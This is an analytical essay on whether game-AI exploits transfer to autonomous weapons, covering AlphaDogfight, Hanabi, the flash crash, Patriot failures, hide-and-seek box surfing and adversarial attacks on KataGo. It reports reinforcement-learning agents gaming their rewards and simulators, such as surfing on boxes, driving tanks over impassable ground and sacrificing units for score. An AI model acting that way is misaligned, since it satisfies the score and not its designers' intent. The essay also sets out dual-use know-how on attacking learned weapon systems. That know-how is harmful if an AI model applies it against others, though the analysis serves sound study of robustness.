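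A head-on attack exposes the attacker to equal damage, so it favors the side that aims better. Both programs knew the enemy's exact position, speed and direction, with no sensor error. Pope and colleagues list damage and flying below 1,000 feet as the ways to lose and mention no penalty for a collision. A real pilot who destroys an enemy at close range may fly into the debris.

Lockheed Martin's engineers saw similar behaviour in two of the three policies in their program. They had not rewarded either policy for getting behind the enemy, and both learned to attack from every side, including head-on. The two companies worked separately but arrived at much the same tactic, probably because they trained their programs under the same rules.

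Besides sharing the same rules, the teams received practice opponents from the laboratory in advance and fought each other's programs in a rehearsal in May 2020. Lockheed Martin trained its program against thirty opponents, some of which imitated its competitors. Two hostile air forces would have different aircraft and no rehearsal. The trials show that a program can beat unfamiliar opponents in a familiar simulator, which supports the performance claim for close combat. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen when unfamiliar weapons first meet.

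AI pilots have since flown a real fighter, the X-62A, and Fortune (2024) reports that some versions were already beating human pilots, but those contests were between a machine and a person. Work on machines fighting machines has continued in simulation. In *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, Li and Castor studied whether machine learning could predict the outcome of two-against-two fights that autonomous programs flew for a later DARPA project.

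### The cruise missile

At one point the organisers added a cruise missile as a target. A cruise missile follows a preset path, so it is much simpler to fight than a jet, and the programs had beaten it in an earlier round. *Fighter aircraft will soon get AI pilots* (The Economist, 2020) reports that the programs struggled this time because their training had since moved on to harder opponents. DeMay told the magazine that a human pilot "would have had no problem".

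Hunter and Bowen note in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that, for this reason, Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt the value of AlphaDogfight as evidence. The episode counts against assuming that a program able to beat a hard opponent can also beat an easy one. But the victories over other jets still count, and the weakness can be partly fixed.

Lockheed Martin's training shows how the problem can arise and one way to address it. The program gave its policies fewer fights against opponents they consistently beat, much as DeepMind's matchmaking did for AlphaStar. But it never let an opponent's share fall below 0.2%, so about 20 of every 10,000 practice fights would still be against the easiest opponent. That may be enough to keep an old skill.

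However, engineers can train a system only against opponents they know about, and Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, expect a clever enemy to change the problem. The change can be simple. An enemy facing interceptors trained on evasive jets might do better with a drone that flies slowly in a straight line.

The best program can also depend on the opponent. Lockheed Martin's engineers tested several versions of their program in 100 fights against each of three test opponents. Against a cautious opponent, one of the last versions won 43 more fights than it lost, while the version they finally entered won 36 more than it lost. Against an aggressive opponent, the entered version did better, with a margin of 49 fights to the other version's 36. An army that does not know which kind of opponent it will meet cannot choose between two such versions with confidence.

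### A difference of one millionth

Pope and colleagues also found that the same program could win a fight on one computer and lose it on another. When they gave identical networks the same inputs on two kinds of graphics chip, the outputs differed by about one part in a million. They suspect the chips round numbers differently. The program chose its controls 50 times a second, so each small difference changed the aircraft's position and therefore its next inputs.

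Differences of this size matter if they grow. Suppose the gap between two runs of the same fight doubles every half-second. After $t$ seconds it is

$$\delta(t) = 10^{-6} \times 2^{\,t/0.5}$$

After ten seconds it has doubled 20 times and is about a million times its original size. A fight in the trials could last 300 seconds.

The engineers reduced the problem by cutting every input to six decimal places and every control setting to two, so most of the tiny differences disappeared before they could build up. Two hostile armies could not agree on such a rule for their weapons. An engineer who had recovered the enemy's software might also need the same chip to reproduce a particular encounter.

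This sensitivity need not change the win rate much, because rounding may turn one win into a loss and another loss into a win. The win rate is what matters in a contest with many rounds, but in a crisis a single encounter may matter most, and the engineers could not reproduce a single encounter.

### StarCraft programs by strangers

Programmers have entered their own programs in StarCraft tournaments since 2010, years before AlphaStar. These tournaments use the original 1998 StarCraft, and the longest-running is part of AIIDE, an academic conference on AI in digital entertainment. The entrants are mostly students and hobbyists who write much of the strategy by hand.

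In 2017, 28 programs entered, and each pair played 110 games. Chris Coxe, an Australian programmer, wrote the winner, ZZZKBot, which relied on very early attacks and won about 83% of its games. CherryPi, from Facebook's AI researchers, won about 69% and finished sixth. A few weeks later, the South Korean professional Song Byung-gu beat all four programs he played, including ZZZKBot and CherryPi. Spectators could therefore infer little from ZZZKBot's success against other programs about how it would do against an expert human.

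Programs in the tournament can save notes about an opponent after a game and use them in later rounds, so both sides can adapt without their authors' help. In this respect the tournament resembles a contest between weapons more closely than AlphaDogfight does. But the organisers publish the programs' code afterwards, whereas armies keep theirs secret. Many entrants build on earlier programs, so two programs with different names may derive from the same one and share its weaknesses.

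Organisers also need a rule for games that neither program can finish. If a game passes about an hour of playing time, the program with the higher in-game score wins. Two programs that regularly beat other opponents can reach a standstill when each waits for the other to attack. This is a mild example of the interaction claim, since the standstill depends on the pairing and may not occur when either program plays a different opponent.

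### Partners who misread each other

StarCraft is a competitive game, so one side's loss is expected. Hanabi, a cooperative card game, is a clearer test of whether separately trained systems can understand each other, because its players have exactly the same aim.

In Hanabi, each player holds cards that everyone else can see but the player cannot. The team has to play cards in five colours, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players may help each other only by giving a limited number of hints, each identifying all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. Good players pack extra meaning into these hints. For example, "these cards are red" might also mean "play your newest card now". Three wrong plays end the game, and in the version researchers use, the team then scores zero.

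Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer and colleagues tested such conventions in their 2020 paper *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They trained the same kind of program several times from different random starts, then paired programs from separate runs in the two-player game.

| Training method | Score with its own copy | Score with a partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 |
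| Self-play with shuffled colours | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| Shuffled colours, plus practice at guessing one's own cards | 24.1 | 22.1 |

Agents trained by ordinary self-play worked together almost perfectly within a training run but were almost useless when paired with agents from other runs, because each run had developed its own code. If a code has $m$ signals, each equally likely to have either of two meanings, two independent runs will agree on the whole code with probability $2^{-m}$, or 1 in 32 for five signals.

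The remedy works by making arbitrary codes useless during training. If one copy of the program sees a card as red and its partner sees the same card as blue, a rule that gives red a special meaning will fail, so the copies have to find conventions that do not depend on the names of colours. The two copies of DORA that did badly together at Diplomacy had the same trouble with conventions, but they were also competing. A clash of interests cannot explain the failure in Hanabi, because the players share the same goal.

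Opposing weapons are generally not designed to cooperate, but in a crisis they may need to interpret each other's movements correctly for a few seconds. A drone that turns away sharply may be retreating or making room to attack. Each side's drones could learn a consistent interpretation of that turn by training with copies of themselves, and the two sides' interpretations could be opposite. Hu and colleagues' remedy required both partners to train the same way and someone to know in advance which features of the game were interchangeable. Even if rival armies agreed on signals, they would still have to trust each other not to use them to deceive.

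### Thirty-six minutes of trading

On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs from many firms interacted in the American markets and helped cause the "flash crash". That September, two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published a joint report tracing the crash to a large order to sell E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index.

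An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

| Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The firm's program began to sell. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, were among the first buyers. |
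| 2:41 to 2:44 | The high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. The price fell about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but ended up buying only about 200 more than they sold. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to recover. |

The selling program took high volume as a sign that plenty of people wanted to buy. But much of the volume came from the high-frequency traders passing the same contracts around. A simple model shows how the two kinds of program could feed each other. Let $B$ be the ordinary trading each minute, $s_t$ the number of contracts the program sells in minute $t$, and $k$ the number of times other programs resell each of those contracts. Then

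$$s_{t+1} = 0.09\,\big[B + (1+k)\,s_t\big]$$

With no reselling, the program settles at selling about 10% of $B$ each minute. If each contract changes hands five more times, it settles at about 20%. Once $k$ is above about 10, sales keep growing until something else stops them. The problem comes from combining the rule "sell 9% of volume" with quick reselling, each of which is harmless by itself.

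The disruption spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their value moments before, some as low as a penny. The exchanges later cancelled the trades.

The crash is the strongest real case for the interaction claim, because it involved separately built programs that responded to one another faster than people could follow. But it was easier to stop than a battle would be. The programs were trying to make money rather than destroy each other, and they all traded under common regulators. One exchange could pause trading in the contract for everyone, and the authorities could cancel the worst trades afterward, which is impossible with a missile strike.

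The regulators also had far better evidence than an army would. They could collect trading records from all sides, yet their report did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel. American prosecutors charged him in 2015 with contributing to the crash, and in 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed. If regulators with records from all sides could miss a possible cause, two hostile governments, each with only its own records, could easily blame the wrong thing.

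### The Patriot batteries of 2003

Automated weapons have also misidentified other equipment in combat. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The British inquiry into the first case found that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The jet's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The Patriot crew had little time to decide and believed they were under attack. In the second case, the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

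The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. The board noted that the system had engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights. If it mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. The board also found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software.

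People flew the aircraft and crewed the batteries in both incidents, so these were not fights between machines. A third incident, on 24 March, came closer. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the jet's warning equipment alerted the pilot that a radar was targeting him. He fired a missile that hit the radar, and nobody was hurt. Each system had responded to the other, and the pilot trusted his equipment. If software had also made his decision, very little human judgment would have been involved.

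All the equipment in these incidents belonged to allies, who had shared identification signals and strong reasons to avoid fighting each other. Opposing weapons would lack those protections. But air-defence crews in a war usually want to shoot down enemy aircraft, so some of these errors would not be errors between enemies. The Patriot cases are most relevant to a crisis before a war, when firing on the other side's aircraft could be just as much of a mistake.

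### Drones against drones

None of the encounters that Muchitsch, Defence Blog and Euromaidan Press describe from the air war over Ukraine in 2025 and 2026 shows two autonomous drones producing behaviour that neither side had foreseen. That war is the obvious place to look for a direct case of this.

One reason is that many attack drones still fly a set route, so they do not respond to the interceptor. Jammers on the attacking drone bring the two sides closer to interacting. If a jammer cuts the interceptor's video link and software on the interceptor takes over, one machine's action has changed the other's behavior without a person choosing either step. If the attacking drone then responded, for example by turning when it sensed the interceptor closing in, each machine would be reacting to the other.

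An unforeseen interaction could also go unrecognised. A collision or a strange turn lasts a few seconds and often destroys both drones. To tell an interaction from an ordinary malfunction, investigators would need to know what each drone sensed and how its software responded. Regulators could demand these records from every firm after the flash crash, but Ukraine and Russia each have, at best, their own drone's data and whatever they can recover from the other's wreckage.

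## Which kinds of exploit would have a counterpart between opposing weapons?

Most of the famous exploits that game-playing systems have found would fail in a war. Whether an exploit carries over depends on what it takes advantage of, which can be a flaw in the simulator, a gap in the reward, an unforeseen but legal use of the rules, or a weakness in the opponent's policy. One way to tell these apart is to ask what someone would have to fix to stop the exploit.

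| What the exploit uses | What needs repair | Example from a game or simulation | Possible counterpart in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the simulator | The simulated physics | Riding a box across the floor | A fault in a real sensor or its software |
| A gap in the reward | The scoring | Trading valuable units for cheap ones | Bait that the enemy's weapon overvalues |
| An unforeseen legal move | The rules | An odd but winning fleet | A new use of equipment, or of limits the enemy sets itself |
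| A weakness in the opponent | The opponent's policy | Capturing a ring of stones in Go | A manoeuvre that the enemy's weapon misjudges |

### Surfing on boxes

The best-known simulator exploit comes from a game of hide-and-seek. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Players could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game. After that, the hiders scored +1 while all of them were hidden and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. Neither team was rewarded directly for using the boxes or ramps.

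Both teams learned by self-play and went through six stages.

| What the players learned | When |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | At the start |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | After about 25 million games |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | About 75 million games later |
| Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | About 10 million games later |
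| Seekers "surf" to the shelters on boxes | After 380 million games in total |
| Hiders lock every box before building | Soon afterwards |

The seekers pushed a box up to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box, took hold of it and rode it to the shelter. The researchers had not expected any new strategies after the ramps were locked. This one worked because the simulator let players push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. A person standing on a real crate cannot move it this way.

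Baker and colleagues found that their players were very good at exploiting small inaccuracies of this kind. Some hiders ran out of the play area behind a box, so the engineers deducted 10 points from players who went too far. OpenAI's videos also show hiders forcing ramps out of the area, and seekers launching themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle.

The shelters and ramps, by contrast, would work in a real room. The same training run produced both sensible inventions and impossible ones, and the score did not show which were which.

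### Tanks on impassable ground

Military simulators have the same problem. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes an artificial commander trained for the US Army Research Laboratory to lead a brigade across a desert riverbed that vehicles could cross at only a few points. The researchers built the scenario in both a modified StarCraft II and a military simulator called OpSim. In early experiments, the commander found a flaw that let armoured vehicles drive over impassable terrain.

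Goecks and colleagues warn that people often discover such loopholes only after training, when they examine what the finished policy does. Exploiting a loophole raises the score, so the score alone does not reveal the problem.

On real ground the tanks would get stuck, so this kind of exploit mainly hurts the army whose system learned it. That supports the brittleness claim. Goecks and colleagues also see a benefit, because a learning system can find flaws in a simulator for engineers to fix. But engineers have to recognise a flaw before they can fix it, and a slightly wrong radar echo from a drone's wing is much harder to spot than a tank crossing a ravine.

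Real sensors and software have faults of their own, and those do work in war. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office investigated and traced the failure to the battery's clock. The software counted time in tenths of a second, but the number it stored for a tenth was too small by about $9.5 \times 10^{-8}$ seconds. After 100 hours of continuous running, the battery had counted 3.6 million tenths, so the error was

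$$3.6 \times 10^{6} \times 9.5 \times 10^{-8} \approx 0.34 \text{ seconds}$$

In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud because of a timing error that grew the longer the system ran. After about 100 hours, the error had reached about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the system searched for it in the wrong part of the sky. An enemy who knew about the fault could have waited to attack until a battery had been running for days, but Iraq apparently did not know and got through by luck. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

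The seekers needed 380 million games to discover surfing, and no weapon will get that many attempts against real enemy equipment. Faults like the Patriot's are more likely to be found by engineers taking apart a captured system, or by accident.

### Bait

A weapon learns to exploit a gap in its reward during training. Once it is in the field, its policy is usually fixed and it no longer receives rewards, but it keeps the behaviour it learned. For example, an air-defence system that learned to let drones come close so that it could shoot them would still do so in the field.

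In the StarCraft version of the desert scenario, the commander gained 10 points for crossing the riverbed and lost 10 for retreating. It also gained 10 for each enemy unit destroyed and lost 10 for each of its own. If it destroyed $d$ units and lost $l$, the fighting therefore contributed

$$10\,(d - l)$$

A tank company counted the same as a mortar team in the score. If the enemy sacrificed three mortar teams to destroy two of the commander's tank companies, the commander would still gain 10 points. Goecks and colleagues found that their trained policies would sacrifice units for a higher final score, a trade that a human commander might not accept. They deducted points for losses to discourage this, but say these deductions are hard to balance against the other goals.

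A gap between the scoring rule and the designer's intent usually does little harm in a game, but in a war the other side has a reason to look for it. They can find it without seeing the scoring rule. An opponent who notices that the drones always chase a certain kind of target can build cheap copies of that target.

### Eurisko's fleets

The Conversation recounts that Eurisko, a program by the AI pioneer Doug Lenat, won the 1981 US championship of Traveller, a complex war game in which players design a fleet of 100 ships. According to Lenat's accounts, Eurisko fought large numbers of simulated battles and settled on slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons, while people had favoured faster ones. Lenat threw out the program's bad ideas and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win.

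The organisers overhauled the rules the following year to thwart computers. The new rules made a fleet's agility more important, so Eurisko's fleet destroyed its own damaged ships to stop them slowing the rest, and it won again. According to The Conversation, officials then threatened to abolish the tournament if a computer won a third time, and Lenat retired the program.

Traveller's rules define its physics, so Eurisko's fleets, which followed those rules, did not depend on a physics error. AlphaDogfight's rules likewise allowed head-on gun attacks. Such tricks carry over to war wherever the simulator describes the equipment accurately, so they are fair evidence for the novelty claim. Eurisko's second victory also shows how a repair can create a new loophole, since nobody had a reason to scuttle a damaged ship until the organisers made agility so valuable.

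An enemy can exploit the rules an army sets for its own weapons, although no organiser can revise the rules of the war itself. If a swarm withdraws after firing 200 shots, to keep a clash from escalating, an attacker can send 200 cheap decoys and then advance unopposed. If an interceptor never fires inside an airliner's corridor, a hostile drone can travel safely through it. Such safety rules may still be worth having, but engineers should expect the enemy to learn them.

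### Beating KataGo

Exploits that use an opponent's weakness are the most relevant to opposing weapons, and the best evidence about them comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, a free program that is stronger than AlphaGo. They chose it because earlier attacks of this kind had worked on simulated robots that performed below human level, and might have succeeded only because those robots were weak.

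The researchers had what they call *gray-box access*. They could give KataGo's neural network any position and see its output, but they did not use the numbers inside the network. KataGo's policy was also fixed, so it could not learn from the games it lost.

The researchers trained an attacking program in games against KataGo and updated only the attacker. When searching ahead, the attacker used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. It began with random play and would have lost every game to the full KataGo, so the researchers started it against early, weaker versions. As it improved, they moved on to stronger versions and then let KataGo search further ahead.

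The first attack exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker left a few hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory. KataGo treated them as dead and passed, and the attacker passed too. Under the computer rules KataGo was using, territory containing enemy stones does not count, so KataGo lost. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

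Training a new attacker against the repaired program produced a more serious exploit. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker got KataGo to surround a small group with a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before it lost the ring.

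Training this attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker did well even when KataGo searched far more positions than it needs to beat the best humans.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so extra search is not a practical defence.

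The attacker played Go so badly that amateurs beat it easily, yet it beat KataGo, a program that beats champions. It also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had never met, even though it wrongly predicted that they would reply as KataGo does.

People could also use the method. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied records of the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo account on a public server, and won even after giving it nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) describes him as an amateur. Other people have since used ring attacks to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other programs, so the method transferred between programs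 much better when people used it than when the attacker did.

### Why strength was no protection

A rating measures average performance. Let $\mu(B)$ be the share of games a program plays against opponent $B$, and $w_B$ its chance of winning them. The average and the worst case are

$$\bar{w} = \sum_B \mu(B)\, w_B \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_{\min} = \min_B w_B$$

If one opponent in a million builds rings and the program always loses to it, the program's average win rate falls by 0.0001 percentage points. That drop is too small to show up in any rating, but an enemy can choose to use the same strategy every time.

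A policy that played a true equilibrium would win at least half its games against any opponent if it played each colour equally often. KataGo won 2.7% of its games against the ring attacker when it searched 4,096 positions, which is at least 47 percentage points below that minimum.

Self-play should in theory approach an equilibrium, and it does remove weaknesses that are easy to find. But both players in KataGo's training games had the same blind spot, so training gave neither much incentive to build rings. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator explains what probably goes wrong. A group of stones survives if it has enough secure empty points, called eyes. Players usually judge an eye by the four points diagonal to it, and consider it false if the opponent controls at least two of them. This rule of thumb fails for a group that loops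 back on itself, where apparently false eyes can keep the group alive. Such groups are rare in training, so the network applies what it has learned from ordinary groups to them. Wu notes that people can be fooled too, but usually understand the exception after a few examples.

Similarly, an interceptor trained almost entirely on drones that fly straight or dodge may have an excellent record and still misjudge a drone that circles.

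### Four years of repairs

Since December 2022, KataGo's training has included games that start from ring positions, at first 0.08% of the total. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version searching 32 positions. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 positions.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For the second defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, in case the older design was causing the vulnerability.

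| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helped KataGo somewhat. *Beyond the Board* reports that the attacker in the first row won only 27% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions.

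Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo. It would give away two stones for no reason and then need to recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. KataGo made this mistake even though its network had an input marking the moves this rule forbids. The "gift attack," which exploits the mistake, won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions.

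In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. The defended program was still vulnerable to an attacker from outside the experiment, which used less than 5% of the program's total training computation. This attacker won 81% of games at 512 positions, but only 4% at 4,096. The defence had made attacks harder without preventing the whole class, and the new rings looked much like the old ones to a human.

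Some later results look better but leave the main problem open. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues (2024) combined a transformer with the older type of network, and the estimated chance of a successful attack fell from 70% to 24% on 24 recorded games. They did not train a new attacker against their network, the step that broke the other defences. In August 2026 KataGo released transformer networks. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports that they misread complicated fights less often, but its report concerns ordinary play, not deliberate attacks. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is still unsolved because rings can combine with other features of the board in too many ways to cover by example.

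A natural next step is to train against a wider range of opponents, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's exploiters. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested league training and similar methods in a different two-player contest and found they generally made policies harder to exploit than single-player training did. After training, a new exploiter still beat the policies from every method more than half the time.

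### What an attacker would need

Conditions in Go favored the attackers. They had a working copy of KataGo, its policy stayed fixed, the simulator was perfect, and they could play as many games as they could pay for. An army would have to find a substitute for each of these advantages.

Computing power is the easiest requirement for an attacker to meet. Training the ring attacker took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single V100, a graphics chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017, or less than nine days on 256 such chips. The further training that beat the first defence would have taken four or five days on the same number of chips.

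A copy of the enemy's policy is harder to get, but engineers may recover one from a crashed drone, as with the code from Zaporizhzhia. A spy or hacker could also steal one without a crash. Encryption can make a captured computer useless to the attacker, but if it doesn't, the attacker has more than gray-box access, because the network's weights are in the same memory.

A captured copy of a weapon also goes out of date when the enemy updates its weapons. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on the strongest KataGo network worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one. Attacks developed on the early, weak version did not work well on later ones. An army that updates its weapons every few weeks may therefore be safe from an attack developed on wreckage captured months earlier, as long as the updates change how the weapons behave.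 But KataGo's developers updated it for years, and new forms of the ring attack kept working.

Without a copy, an attacker can practise on a similar system. Wang and colleagues suggest developing an attack on an open-source program and then using it on a secret one. The 3.5% success rate against ELF OpenGo is low for a Go player, but an attacker with cheap drones can try repeatedly. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty is

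$$1 - (1 - 0.035)^{20} \approx 51\%$$

A 3.5% success rate would help only against a defence that otherwise stops nearly everything, since ordinary attack drones already get through more often than that in Ukraine. An exploit should transfer best if both armies build on the same commercial model or train on the same public images.

An opponent may be able to find crude weaknesses just by watching a system. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre describes how US Marines spent several days helping engineers train a robot to detect people, then tried to sneak up on it. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight Marines. They had no copy of the software and needed only one attempt each, but they had seen that the robot was trained on people walking.

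Finding an exploit as intricate as the ring attack takes many more trials, so it requires a simulator. For two drones, the simulator has to reproduce both sides' sensors, and an attack that depends on a tiny error in the simulated camera will fail outdoors, just as a seeker's box surfing would fail with a real box. The exploits most likely to work on real drones are coarse ones that a person could describe and repeat, as Pelrine did.

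### Secrecy and accident

These requirements make a reasonable case for secrecy. KataGo's developers help attackers by publishing every version of the network, which no army does with its weapons' software. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before the team trained a program to look for them. If years of public play did not reveal the ring attack, an enemy who sees a weapon only in combat might never find a similar flaw in it.

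Experience with Go is not good evidence that opposing weapons are unlikely to trigger each other's weaknesses by accident, because most people who play Go learned from the same traditions and programs, so their games resemble the ones KataGo trained on.

Separately built weapons share no such tradition, so each may behave in ways the other has never encountered. For example, one side's engineers might choose a sharp turn to save battery power, and the other side's interceptor might happen to misjudge that movement.

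The Scud attack at Dhahran shows that a weapon can benefit from a hidden fault in an enemy's system without anyone intending it. Secrecy did not prevent this, because the fault appeared in normal use. Secrecy can even make such accidents more likely, because fewer outsiders can test the system. Israeli forces had noticed the Patriot's timing error and reported it two weeks before the attack, which they could do only because they operated the same equipment.

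So secrecy protects mainly against deliberate attacks that need a copy and many trials. It gives little protection against a fault that ordinary behaviour can trigger, and it protects less after the first accident. If a drone gets through because it happened to circle, the side that launched it may notice and send many more that circle, without needing to understand why it worked. An army that retrains its drones on records of successful flights could reinforce the circling automatically, while the defenders are still working out whether the first case was a malfunction.
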